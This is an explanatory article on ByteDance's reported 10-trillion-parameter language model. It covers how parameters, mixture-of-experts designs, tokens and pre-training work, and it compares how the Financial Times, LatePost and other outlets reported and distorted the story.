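# ByteDance's Reported 10-Trillion-Parameter AI Model

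## ByteDance and how large language models are built

ByteDance is a Chinese internet company, best known abroad for owning the video app TikTok. It also develops large language models, which write text by predicting it one small piece at a time and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 7 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has.

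### The company, its AI division and its assistant

Zhang Yiming and his friend Liang Rubo, now chief executive, founded ByteDance in Beijing in 2012. The company grew from Toutiao, a news aggregator, to the short-video app Douyin in 2016 and its international sister TikTok a year later (Gordon, 2025, *China’s ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S*). Zhang still follows AI closely, often meeting researchers and studying technical papers with help from a dedicated team, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development*.

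The company set up Seed, its AI research division, in early 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. Seed has about 1,000 people and makes the models, while a separate team, Flow, builds the apps that run on them. The main app is Doubao, an AI assistant that ByteDance launched in August 2023. By late 2025 it had 157 million monthly users, more than any other AI app in China. Seed's language models are also named Seed (Seed 2.0 and Seed 2.1 both came out in 2026), but press reports often call them Doubao as well.

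Zhu Wenjia, who joined ByteDance in 2015 and once ran Toutiao, led Seed at the start. Wu Yonghui joined in early 2025 after 17 years at Google. Osawa and Victor's *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies* described him as one of the key researchers in charge of Google's Gemini models. He reported directly to Liang, in a role that TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025) likened to chief scientist. Accounts of the handover differ slightly. 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，知情人士称下一步或创业* (2026) dates Wu's takeover of Seed to early 2025. According to Leiphone's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, Wu ran the foundation models and Zhu ran their applications until Zhu began reporting to Wu in October 2025.

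Zhu remains a senior figure at Seed, and much of what the company has disclosed about its plans comes from him. On 3 December 2026 he gave a talk at a ByteDance scholarship ceremony. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) described it as the first time anyone in Seed's management had systematically explained the division's technical thinking in public.

### Parameters

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units, or "neurons". The output of one layer feeds the next. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia use an example small enough to count by hand, with three inputs, a middle layer of four neurons and a final layer of two.

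Each neuron in the middle layer takes the three inputs, multiplies each by a number of its own (a weight), adds up the results, and then adds one further number (a bias). It passes the sum through a simple fixed function, for instance one that turns every negative sum into zero. With inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, the neuron's output is

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

and it has four parameters: w₁, w₂, w₃ and b. The connections from the inputs to the middle layer need 3 × 4 = 12 weights, and those from the middle layer to the final one need 4 × 2 = 8. The six neurons have one bias each, so the network has 20 + 6 = 26 parameters. The inputs are not parameters. They change every time someone uses the network, whereas the 26 numbers stay put once training is over.

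Parameter counts grow from 26 to trillions mostly through multiplication. Every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, so two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons need a million weights, and two layers of 10,000 need 100 million. A large model stacks many such layers. *LLMs contain a LOT of parameters. But what’s a parameter?* (Heaven, 2026) notes that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Ten trillion is about 57 times that, and about 385 billion times the number in the classroom example.

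According to a rough breakdown in the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows*, about half the parameters in a typical mid-sized model are in "feed-forward" layers, which work much like the small network above. About 38% are in "attention" layers, which identify which other words in a passage matter for the word being processed. What the model has learned about language or the world is spread across very many parameters, so nobody can usually point to the one that holds a given fact.

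### Mixture of experts

In the 26-parameter network, every parameter takes part in every calculation, which makes it a "dense" model. The computation needed to run a dense model grows in proportion to its size, so many of the largest models now use a different design called a mixture of experts. It replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many smaller parallel blocks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each piece of text and sends that piece through only the few with the highest scores. The name "expert" is slightly misleading, because the blocks develop their division of labour during training and nobody assigns them a subject.

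Such a model has two sizes. Its total parameters are all the numbers it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses on any one piece of text. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI released one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, or 3.7% of the total. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, K3 has 896 experts to choose from and activates 16 of them, or under 2%. The active share of the parameters is higher because some parts of the network, such as the attention layers and two additional "shared" experts, are always active.

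The amount of arithmetic depends mainly on the active parameter count, while memory depends on the total, since the next piece of text may need experts that the last one didn't use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a dense model and a mixture of experts trained on the same amount of text. The dense model has 8.59 billion parameters, all of them active. The mixture of experts stores 32.14 billion, nearly four times as many, but uses only 3.83 billion at a time, less than half as many as the dense model.

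The headline figure for a mixture-of-experts model is usually its total parameter count, which doesn't show how much computation the model needs per word. Palyekar, who summarised the August report for Reuters, gave one number for ByteDance's model and no count of active parameters.

### Tokens

The "pieces" of text are called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before training, the developer chooses a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model then processes only those tokens. Developers also measure training text in tokens, but the count depends on the tokenizer. The report on a Korean model, *Motif 3* (2026), gives its training text as about 12.5 trillion tokens, and adds that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared. A 20% gap between two laboratories' token counts may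 therefore reflect only a difference in tokenizers.

Companies also count the tokens processed when people use a finished model. TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026) gives the daily usage of ByteDance's Doubao models in June 2026. This figure measures how much people use the models, not how much text the models were trained on.

### Pre-training

Developers make the most consequential choices before training starts. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from South Korea's national AI programme, illustrates the usual order. The developers had 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days. They estimated how many arithmetic operations (FLOPs) the chips could perform in that time, then compared designs within that limit. They chose a design with 688 billion total parameters, 33 billion of them active. Developers thus set the number of parameters first, and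 training determines their values. A model can have 10 trillion parameters on the first day of training, when their values are still close to random and the model can do nothing useful.

Pre-training is the first and longest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes an error, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program calculates which direction to adjust each parameter to lower the loss, then adjusts them all slightly. LLM-jp-4's dense model went through 3.5 million such steps, each on a large batch of text, for a total of about 10.5 trillion tokens.

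According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months for general-purpose models and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The Financial Times reported that it typically takes three to six months. This stage produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but mostly continues whatever text it receives.

The network's size and layout normally stay fixed throughout training, but the data can change. Motif 3's training began with 19 datasets and expanded to 57 as it went on, and the second phase of LLM-jp-4's pre-training used a larger share of mathematics and code.

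Training can also go wrong. In the second half of 2025, training of ByteDance's next Doubao model became unstable as the model grew, and for a time could not continue, according to reporting by the Chinese outlet LatePost that 雷峰网 cites. Several teams spent about three months changing the architecture and the training data before Doubao 2.0 came out, just ahead of the Chinese New Year in February 2026. Training can also finish on schedule but produce a larger model that is not much better. Zhu acknowledged this in his December talk, whose text appears in 王 (2026), *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*, when he said that training a large model makes sense only with a big increase in high-quality data.

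### Synthetic data and distillation

Some of that data is now synthetic, meaning that a model generated it, either the developer's own or someone else's. Much of this output is unusable. Zhu estimated that a laboratory wanting 100 trillion usable tokens might have to generate 1,000 trillion and discard the rest.

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the "teacher". The student learns to imitate the teacher's answers, and often its written-out reasoning, without having to discover them. This can take very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. It also points out that someone must already have built the teacher, so distillation spreads existing abilities but cannot directly push past the best model.

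Synthetic data and distillation overlap. When a developer trains a model on answers collected from a rival's chatbot, the answers are synthetic data and the training is distillation. A company can also distil its own large model into a smaller, cheaper one. The distinction matters for ByteDance, whose leadership told Seed in July 2026 not to distil.

### Post-training and release

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training program rewards the better ones. People may judge which answers are better, or an automatic check may do so in mathematics and programming. Post-training changes the values of the parameters but generally not their number, so the finished model is usually the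 size the developer chose before pre-training.

Seed's organisation follows the same sequence. In August 2026 it created departments for pre-training data, reinforcement learning and two kinds of product post-training, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026). One post-training team works on business applications and agents (software that carries out tasks by itself). Zhu leads the other, which works on conversation for consumers. In mid-October Seed added a department that reports to Wu and whose duties include safety evaluation.

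Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. A model that does well on tests can still disappoint in ordinary use. To become a product, a model also needs other software, such as a chat window, web search, and filters for harmful content. Doubao is one such product, and Seed's models generate its answers.

When developers release a model, they decide who gets its parameters. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that users can modify K3 and run it on their own machines. Moonshot cannot take those copies back, even if faults are found later. With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's servers and never see the parameters, and the developer can change or withdraw the model at any time.

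According to The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier*, ByteDance's new model is meant to rival Mythos, a leading closed model from the American company Anthropic. Industry estimates suggest that Anthropic's other leading model, Fable, is smaller than Mythos, but Anthropic does not disclose the size of either.

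## What was reported, by whom, and what is known since

Nearly everything known about the model comes from two news stories, published less than a day apart in August 2026 by the Financial Times and LatePost. Both relied on unnamed sources. They differ on the model's size and on whether its training had begun. ByteDance has not publicly confirmed or denied either story, and as of 7 December 2026 it had not announced or released such a model.

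### The Financial Times story

The newspaper published its story on Friday 7 August, and OODA Loop's *ByteDance targets mega AI model nearing Anthropic's Mythos* reproduced the opening. The story's main and best-supported claim came from three people with knowledge of the matter, who said ByteDance was at an early stage of training a model with "as many as 10tn" parameters. That is more than three times the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the largest Chinese model released by then.

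The Financial Times wrote "as many as" 10 trillion parameters, which is an upper limit, so a model with 6 trillion would also fit the claim. It also wrote that the model "could approach" the size of Mythos, which industry estimates put at about 8 trillion. A 10-trillion-parameter model would be a quarter larger than that, so the reporters probably did not assume that the model would reach the upper limit.

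Only one of the three people gave further details about the training. This person said the model was in pre-training, which typically takes three to six months, and that ByteDance would then fine-tune it and release it "if all goes well". The three to six months is a general figure for pre-training, not a schedule for this model, and nobody gave a start date.

The Financial Times added that the exact size would be settled only at a later stage. It did not attribute that sentence separately, but the sentence comes straight after the one person's account, and 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026) credited it to the same person. So three people gave the ceiling and said that training had begun, but probably only one said that this was pre-training and that the size was still open.

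"With knowledge of the matter" is loose enough to cover an engineer on the project, a manager who approved its budget or a supplier who heard about it. If three people had all attended the same briefing, their three accounts would also add little to one.

Reuters reported the same day, in an article by Palyekar, that it could not immediately verify the story and that ByteDance did not immediately respond. ByteDance had still not responded when 智东西 published its article just before midnight in Beijing.

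### LatePost's story

陈 and 高 (2026) had reported for LatePost at nine the evening before that ByteDance was "discussing" training a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, in *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响*. They presented this as exclusive information and did not say how many people it came from. They wrote that the plan was at an early stage and did not mean ByteDance would necessarily release a model.

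They also said that Xiang Liang, who heads the Seed Foundation team, would lead the work with Shen Ke, who is responsible for the language models' pre-training data. Xiang joined ByteDance in 2016 and used to run its machine-learning platform. Shen joined after graduating from Tsinghua University in 2018. Both rose through the part of the company that builds search, advertising and recommendation systems. Seed was still dividing up duties and allocating resources for the project.

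Much of the article is about why ByteDance would want such a jump in size. In mid-February, Seed released Seed 2.0, a key model of Wu Yonghui's time in charge, to a limited response. At almost the same time, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5, which the market saw as the first Chinese model on a par with Anthropic's Opus series. Kimi K3 followed in July, and several outside evaluations placed it close to the leading closed models from abroad. Several people at ByteDance told LatePost that many Seed teams had spent the first half of the year asking what had gone wrong. One conclusion was that Seed should stop chasing its rivals with models of the existing size and move directly to a model several times the size of theirs. A person close to Seed compared this to a gamble.

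ByteDance had recently won a similar bet on video. In 2025 most companies working on video generation thought larger pre-training runs would bring little further improvement, so they moved their effort to post-training. According to 陈 and 高, the rival company Kuaishou tried a larger model but abandoned it partway through. ByteDance's Seedance team instead put more money and computing power into pre-training. After almost a year, it released Seedance 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion parameters, in February 2026. The model quickly became known as the strongest of its kind.

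Seedance 2.0 is a less encouraging precedent than it looks, since a model of 5 trillion parameters would be 25 times its size and one of 10 trillion would be 50 times. LatePost reported that Seedance's core algorithm team had only about a dozen people. A very large language model needs systems engineering on a much larger scale, much more varied data, and close cooperation between departments that were used to competing with each other.

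### Five trillion or ten, discussing or training

| | LatePost, 6 August | Financial Times, 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | more than 5 trillion | as many as 10 trillion |
| Stage | under discussion | in pre-training |
| People behind the size | number not given | three |
| Release | not certain | "if all goes well" |

The two sizes do not strictly contradict each other, because LatePost gave a minimum of 5 trillion parameters and the Financial Times a maximum of 10 trillion. ByteDance may have been considering several sizes in that range, with LatePost's sources mentioning the smallest and the Financial Times's sources the largest.

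LatePost's account of the motive fits the upper part of the range better. Seed reportedly wanted several times as many parameters as its competitors, and 10 trillion is about 3.6 times the size of Kimi K3, while 5 trillion is only about 1.8 times. This is an inference from one phrase, which may have been imprecise.

The disagreement about the stage is harder to resolve, because a company still discussing whether to train a model is not yet training it. One outlet may have relied on older information, from people who had last heard about the project in July and described a discussion that had since ended in a decision. The stories could also concern two different models, although commentators have generally assumed that there is only one. 钛媒体's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026) combined the two stories a week later when it named Xiang Liang as the leader of the 10-trillion project, but it cited no new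 source for the connection. A third possibility is that one of the outlets was wrong.

Another explanation is that Seed was running trials. Before a laboratory commits thousands of chips to a months-long run, it trains smaller models with the same design, and it may briefly train the full-size model to test whether the system runs reliably. It would be fair for an engineer to call this work pre-training and for a manager to say that the company was still discussing the model. Trials would also explain why the size was not yet fixed.

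Some of what ByteDance has disclosed since is consistent with trials. Zhu Wenjia said in his December talk, whose text 王 published, that Seed had spent the year exploring training at larger scale, improving low-precision training (which stores numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time) and making runs more stable. Seed created its single department for pre-training data only in mid-August. Starting the main run just before reorganising the people who supply its data would have been odd, although a developer can change the data during a run.

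Trials at several sizes, with the main run not yet started or only just started, would account for most of what the two stories reported. This is conjecture, as nobody has reported such trials for this model. The three-to-six-month figure also counts against it, because that length suits a main run, whereas small trials often take days or weeks. The person who gave the figure may have been describing the whole stage, including trials, or may have meant exactly what the newspaper printed.

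### How the size can still be open

A developer normally chooses the number of parameters before training begins, but there are several ways ByteDance could be pre-training a model whose size it had not settled.

Developers ordinarily run smaller trials before settling on a model's size. They train a series of models, each a few times larger than the last, record how low the loss gets for each, and extend the resulting curve to sizes they have not tried. The computation for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a trial with a tenth of each takes about a hundredth of the computation of the full run. If the curve suggests that going from 5 to 10 trillion parameters would barely lower the loss with the data available, the developer can choose the smaller size and avoid the extra computation. The people involved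 would therefore know the upper limit months before they knew the final size.

Seed settled the size of Seedance 2.0 before the main training run. In late 2025, the researcher Zeng Yan proposed a video model with at least 200 billion parameters, while others on the team thought 100 billion was safer. According to 雷峰网, which cites the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Seed held a formal review, where Wu Yonghui and Zhou Chang, who led visual generation, backed the larger version. The options differed by a factor of two, as 5 and 10 trillion do. If Seed handled the language model the same way, an undecided size in August would mean that the review had not yet happened.

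A developer can also enlarge a model that is already partly trained. In a mixture of experts, the developer can copy each expert, make small changes to the copies and continue training, so that the copies gradually diverge from the originals. Based on Kimi K3's published figures, its 896 experts hold about 98% of its 2.8 trillion parameters, if they are all the same size and 16 are active at a time. A 5-trillion-parameter model with the same proportions would grow to about 9.9 trillion if its developer duplicated every expert. The arithmetic per token would hardly change as long as the router still sent each token to the same number of experts. No source reports that ByteDance plans to do this.

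A training run can also go badly enough to force a design change, as happened with Doubao 2.0 in 2025. After that experience, ByteDance has good reason not to promise a final number at the start of a much larger run.

Finally, "model size" may have meant the size of the model ByteDance would release. ByteDance could train a 10-trillion-parameter model, decide it was too expensive to run for hundreds of millions of users, and release a smaller one distilled from it. In that case, the size of the large model might have been fixed from the start.

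### August to December

The next notable mention of the project came on 20 August, in TechNode's coverage of the reorganisation at Seed. TechNode cited separate reports that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, and added that the plan was at an early stage and that the company had not officially announced it as a product. This repeated LatePost's account from two weeks earlier and added no new reporting on the model, so it doesn't show that the plan had stayed at 5 trillion or that training had not begun.

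In November the founder, Zhang Yiming, spoke to ByteDance's AI staff. 杨 (2026), in *张一鸣：字节有能力与 Anthropic 和 OpenAI 竞争，但追平前沿最早要到 2029 年*, relayed a Bloomberg report of the meeting. Zhang said that ByteDance could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not catch up until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. He also said that Seed's language models were pre-trained on orders of magnitude less data than those of the leading competitors. If the very large model was on course to appear in early 2027, Zhang evidently did not expect it to close the gap by itself.

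Some of the November coverage that looked like fresh news about the model was most likely the Financial Times story again. 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, a commentary of 19 November, described Zhang's remarks as coming at the same time as foreign reports that Seed was pre-training a model of up to 10 trillion parameters, but the figure was the same as in August and there were no new details about the run. Elsewhere the commentary gives the scale as "5 or 10 trillion", which suggests that its writers did not know which figure was right either. They added that ByteDance wanted its next model to handle language, code, images and speech in a single network.

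Zhu Wenjia's talk on 3 December is the closest thing to an official statement. 邓 and 张, who reported it that day as a list of main points, wrote that the next generation of Seed's model would have a "significantly" larger number of parameters, and that computing power, data, stability and training efficiency would also have to reach a higher level. The text that Seed published on its official account does not include "significantly" in the corresponding sentence, where Zhu says that ByteDance should concentrate its limited resources on making the next generation's base model larger. He may have said "significantly" in the talk, or the journalists may have added it when they condensed what he said.

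Neither version includes a figure or a date, or specifies what the model would be larger than. A model with 10 trillion parameters would count as larger, but one with 3 trillion might too. Zhu did not mention the August stories, but the "next generation" is probably the model they described.

Zhu did confirm the direction on the record, saying that ByteDance could not make a real breakthrough without a large model of its own and that it had to get scaling right even if this took longer and cost more. He also said that the pre-training loss of Seed's internal models had fallen fairly quickly during 2026, so Seed was certainly pre-training something this year. But he did not say how large those models were, and Seed would have needed pre-training for its ordinary releases anyway.

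The sentence about the next model is also worded as an aim. The Financial Times had reported four months earlier that pre-training was under way. The wording would fit a model whose main run had not started, but it would fit equally well if an executive wanted to avoid disclosing a run in progress. On 6 December, 吕 (2026) summed up Seed's course in *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度* as developing its own models, expanding pre-training and improving its data and efficiency, again without giving a name, size or date for a new model.

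### The timetable

If pre-training began around the time of the Financial Times story, a run of three to six months would end between early November 2026 and early February 2027. The story described the work as early-stage, so pre-training may have started some weeks before it, which would make both dates earlier. Post-training and testing come afterwards.

index.vn's *Former ByteDance engineer says China's AI industry remains far behind the US* provides one outside check on this. The engineer estimated that ByteDance could complete a round of pre-training and post-training in about half a year, compared with three months at the top American companies. Counting from early August, the model would be finished in early February 2027. However, he was speaking of ByteDance's training in general, and a model several times larger than any Chinese company has released could well take longer. The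 trouble with Doubao 2.0 caused a delay of about three months. A delay of the same length would push the end of pre-training to between early February and early May 2027.

ByteDance's silence in early December is therefore weak evidence about how the project is going. ByteDance could have finished the run in November and moved on to post-training, or the run could have two months left. If Seed was only running trials in August, the three-to-six-month run began later, if it has begun at all.

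Meanwhile, ByteDance's ordinary model releases have slowed. 钛媒体's *豆包死磕“10万亿*, a commentary of 7 December, noted that Seed had released no major new version of its language model since Doubao 2.1 in June, apart from an upgrade to 2.1 Pro in September. Doubao 2.2, which ByteDance had planned for August, was more than three months late. Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu released new models in the same period.

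The very large model may have taken the people and chips that Doubao 2.2 needed, but the August reorganisation or disappointing test results could also have caused the delay. ByteDance has given no reason. The commentary also mentioned social media rumours that Seed had tightened access to its offices in Beijing's Dinghao building, which would be consistent with a secret project but could have many other explanations. It left open when the very large model would arrive, and described ByteDance as preparing to train one of 5 or even 10 trillion parameters.

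## How news outlets retold the report

On 7 August, news sites in China, the Arab world, Thailand and India published versions of the Financial Times story within about four and a half hours of one another. None of the outlets compared here cited its own source for the model, so their articles add no evidence beyond the original story. The differences between them still matter because many readers saw only a retold version.

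### Reuters and the outlets that relied on it

Reuters ran the story twice. The first item, by Palyekar, was two sentences long and gave no parameter count. It cited a Financial Times report that ByteDance was training a model that could approach the size of Mythos, and said Reuters could not immediately verify this.

Palyekar's fuller version gave the figure of "as many as 10 trillion" and compared it with other models. It said the largest Chinese models before Kimi K3 were LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, and V4-Pro, from the AI company DeepSeek, with 1.6 trillion parameters each. Palyekar also warned that direct comparisons are difficult because Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose the size of their models, and that a parameter count is a rough measure of scale and not necessarily of ability.

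Palyekar's version is careful, but it leaves out how many people the Financial Times spoke to, that a release would follow only "if all goes well", and that the exact size was still open. Such omissions are normal in a short agency story, but many outlets work from Reuters rather than the paywalled Financial Times, so their readers never saw these details either.

The comparison with LongCat-2.0 and V4-Pro helps show which version an outlet used. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026) repeats it and nearly all the rest of the Reuters text, including the sentence saying that Reuters could not verify the story. The Chinese financial site 中财网 also repeats the comparison in *字节跳动10万亿参数AI曝光 规模接近Mythos* (2026), but does not mention Reuters, its failure to verify the story, or the Financial Times' reliance on unnamed people.

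Half an hour earlier, 凤凰网科技 had published a more complete account in Chinese, *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026). It mentions the three people and the undecided size but not LongCat-2.0, so its writer had probably read the Financial Times story itself.

Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, seems to have combined the two versions and introduced an error. In its article *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model*, "the report" means the Financial Times story, and the article says the report "could not independently verify the details". This suggests that the Financial Times doubted its own story, when it was Reuters that could not verify it. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *From TikTok to Frontier AI* used much the same material and attributed the sentence correctly.

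### How the wording changed

The Financial Times wrote that the model had "as many as" 10 trillion parameters and "could approach" the size of Mythos. Other outlets kept most of the facts but used stronger words, especially in their headlines. These outlets include The Next Web, 智东西, the Russian security site SecurityLab and the Thai news agency InfoQuest, whose story appeared on the news site RYT9.

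| Outlet | Wording, in English | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Asharq Al-Awsat | "could match Mythos scale" | "approach" became "match" |
| Free Press Journal | "to rival Anthropic's Mythos" | similar size became rivalry |
| The Next Web | "around 10 trillion"; "meant to rival" Mythos | an upper limit became an estimate, and rivalry became the aim |
| RYT9 | "steps up to challenge Mythos" | similar size became a challenge |
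| 凤凰网科技 | "comparable to Anthropic's most advanced system" | the headline dropped the word "size" |
| 智东西 | "may surpass Mythos 5" | "approach" became "surpass" |
| SecurityLab | "the biggest brain in history" | a very large model became the largest ever |

The Next Web turned the reported upper limit into an estimate by writing "around 10 trillion", which rules out the much smaller sizes that an upper limit allows. The estimate spread further when a Slashdot summary of that article gave the size as "approximately 10 trillion".

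LatePost's figure changed in a similar way. It had reported that ByteDance was discussing a model with *more than* 5 trillion parameters. Less than an hour later, DoNews published *字节跳动拟训练5万亿参数大模型，国内规模之最* (2026), whose headline means that ByteDance "plans to train" a 5-trillion-parameter model. The headline turned a discussion into a plan and dropped "more than", although the text below it was accurate on both points. According to a notice on the page, an AI model generated the text, which leaves the English word "surpass" untranslated in a Chinese sentence. TechNode also used a plain "5 trillion" in its headline two weeks later. Anyone who read only the headlines would have seen 5 trillion and 10 trillion as conflicting figures, but the original stories gave them as a minimum and a maximum.

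Two outlets used the word "rival" when comparing the model's size with that of Mythos. The word suggests similar ability, but a model can be as large as Mythos and much worse. Free Press Journal used it in a headline, though the article compares only size and repeats the warning that size is not necessarily capability. *ByteDance entraîne actuellement un modèle d'IA*, from a French site for software developers, refers to comparable size in its title but uses "rivaliser" (to rival) in its summary. In a headline, "rival" takes less room than "approach the size of".

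The Next Web went further, writing that ByteDance was "not hiding" what it wanted the scale for, although the company had said nothing publicly about the model. The article may be drawing on a broader point in the Financial Times story. 凤凰网科技 wrote, probably based on that story, that the project shows Chinese companies want to overtake their American competitors and not merely catch up. That remark is about the industry's ambition rather than a reported target for this model.

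Entrepreneur Asia Pacific was more careful, calling performance comparisons premature because the model had not finished training. Even so, it described the change from Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters to a possible 10 trillion as a jump "within weeks", although Kimi K3 was already out and ByteDance's model was, at best, months from release.

**From "approach" to "surpass".** 智东西 explained its headline by saying that 10 trillion parameters is more than the roughly 8 trillion that outsiders estimate for Mythos 5. This compares the highest size ByteDance's model might have with a guess about the size of Anthropic's. If ByteDance's model ended up with 7 trillion parameters, it would be smaller than Mythos 5 on the same estimate. SecurityLab's "biggest brain in history" is harder to defend, since nobody outside the American companies knows how large their biggest models are.

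The Financial Times gave three to six months as the typical duration of pre-training alone. 中财网 included fine-tuning and release in that period, so its readers would have expected the finished product by early February 2027 at the latest. 智东西 applied the figure only to pre-training, but wrote that the model was "undergoing a three-to-six-month pre-training", as if this were the timetable for this particular run.

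Two outlets made the sources sound closer to the project than the original reporters said they were. LatePost attributed the comparison with a gamble to a person close to Seed, but IT之家's *国内已知最大规模！消息称字节跳动正讨论训练超5万亿参数模型* (2026) attributes it to one of several people at ByteDance. InfoQuest changed the Financial Times's "people with knowledge of the matter" to "insiders".

### Claims without a traceable source

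In November 字母AI, a Chinese outlet that publishes on 钛媒体, wrote that Zhang Yiming was leading the 10-trillion-parameter project and taking part in it himself. It attributed this to leaks on foreign websites but did not name a website or a person. LatePost's August report, which has the most detail about who would do the work, named Xiang Liang as the project's leader.

In July, Zhang had spoken to Seed's staff about its direction, and in August 钛媒体 had published a commentary whose title means "Zhang Yiming's 10-trillion-parameter model". Outlets retelling the story could easily have turned a founder's support for the project into personal leadership of it. This is a guess, but the claim that Zhang personally leads the project needs better support than 字母AI gave it.

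The Next Web mentioned 20,000 Nvidia chips, but that was a reported figure for Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already trained. Palyekar, 凤凰网科技 and 智东西 gave no chip count for ByteDance's model, so any exact figure would need a separate source.

### One missing character

The most obvious error was in 智东西's headline, which left out the character 万 and so gave the model 10亿 (1 billion) parameters instead of 10万亿 (10 trillion). The article itself has the correct figure.

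Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands, where English groups them by thousands. The character 万 means ten thousand and 亿 means a hundred million, so 万亿 is ten thousand times a hundred million, or one trillion:

10亿 = 10 × 10⁸ = 10⁹, or one billion

10万亿 = 10 × 10⁴ × 10⁸ = 10¹³, or ten trillion

The headline figure was therefore 10,000 times too small. A model with one billion parameters would be 175 times smaller than GPT-3 and about 8,000 times smaller than the estimate for Mythos 5, which the same headline said it might surpass. A reader who knew the field would have noticed the error at once, but a program that collected parameter counts from headlines might have recorded the wrong figure.

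The number was also easy to mistranslate into other languages. In French, "trillion" normally means 10¹⁸, so copying "10 trillion" directly would have overstated the model's size by a factor of a million. The French site correctly wrote "10 000 milliards" (ten thousand billion). InfoQuest, writing in Thai, also gave the correct number, as ten million million.

### A gamble or a race

Many Chinese readers had heard about the project from LatePost's report, or a summary of it, the evening before the Financial Times story. LatePost presented the model as a gamble by a struggling division. The financial site Wallstreetcn republished the article under the headline *“大力出奇迹”！报道：字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，争取领先位置*, which opens with a popular saying that roughly means "brute force works miracles".

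Reuters, Free Press Journal, The Next Web and Entrepreneur Asia Pacific did not mention LatePost, so their readers did not learn that less than a day earlier it had described the model as still under discussion, or that ByteDance might never release it. Their articles were mainly about competition between China and the United States. Free Press Journal introduced its article with the intensifying "US-China AI race", and The Next Web wrote that a Chinese model matching a top Western one would be "a symbolic milestone".

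The contrast is not complete, though. 凤凰网科技 opened with Chinese companies closing the gap with the leading American laboratories and ended with LatePost's account. The French site also mentioned the closing gap in its title. Because the two outlets write in different languages, they probably took the idea from the same source, so the theme of a race may have come from the Financial Times. 智东西 also mentioned both August stories, and concluded that recent safety troubles at Anthropic and OpenAI had given Chinese companies an opening.

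If the model is an entry in a race, its size is a sign of how close China is to the United States. In LatePost's less flattering account, Seed was considering a very large model partly because its existing ones had disappointed. LatePost had spoken to people at ByteDance about the reasons for the project, so its account is better evidence of the motive than general remarks about national rivalry.

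### The Cola2 "roadmap"

字母AI's November commentary also made a bigger claim in its title, that a new paper by Zeng Yan's team "is the roadmap" for ByteDance's 10-trillion-parameter model. Zeng had argued in late 2025 for making the Seedance team's next-generation model larger. *Cola2* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the paper in question, is dated 23 October and lists her as project lead.

Cola2 is an experimental way of generating text that borrows from video models. Instead of producing one token after another, it first produces a compressed outline and then turns it into words, in three steps:

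1. During training, an encoder cuts text into short spans, about two tokens long on average in most of the tests, and compresses each span into a list of numbers.
2. A second network learns to generate such lists by starting from random noise and removing it gradually. This method, diffusion, is the one that video generators commonly use.
3. A decoder turns the lists into tokens.

The network that generates the outline had about 4 billion parameters in the paper's main model, so a 10-trillion-parameter model would be 2,500 times larger. Guo and colleagues also tried generators of up to 32 billion parameters in a test of one design choice, but 10 trillion is still more than 300 times that. They trained the main model on 346 billion tokens. In their comparisons, they used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and did not refer to the size of Kimi K3 or Mythos.

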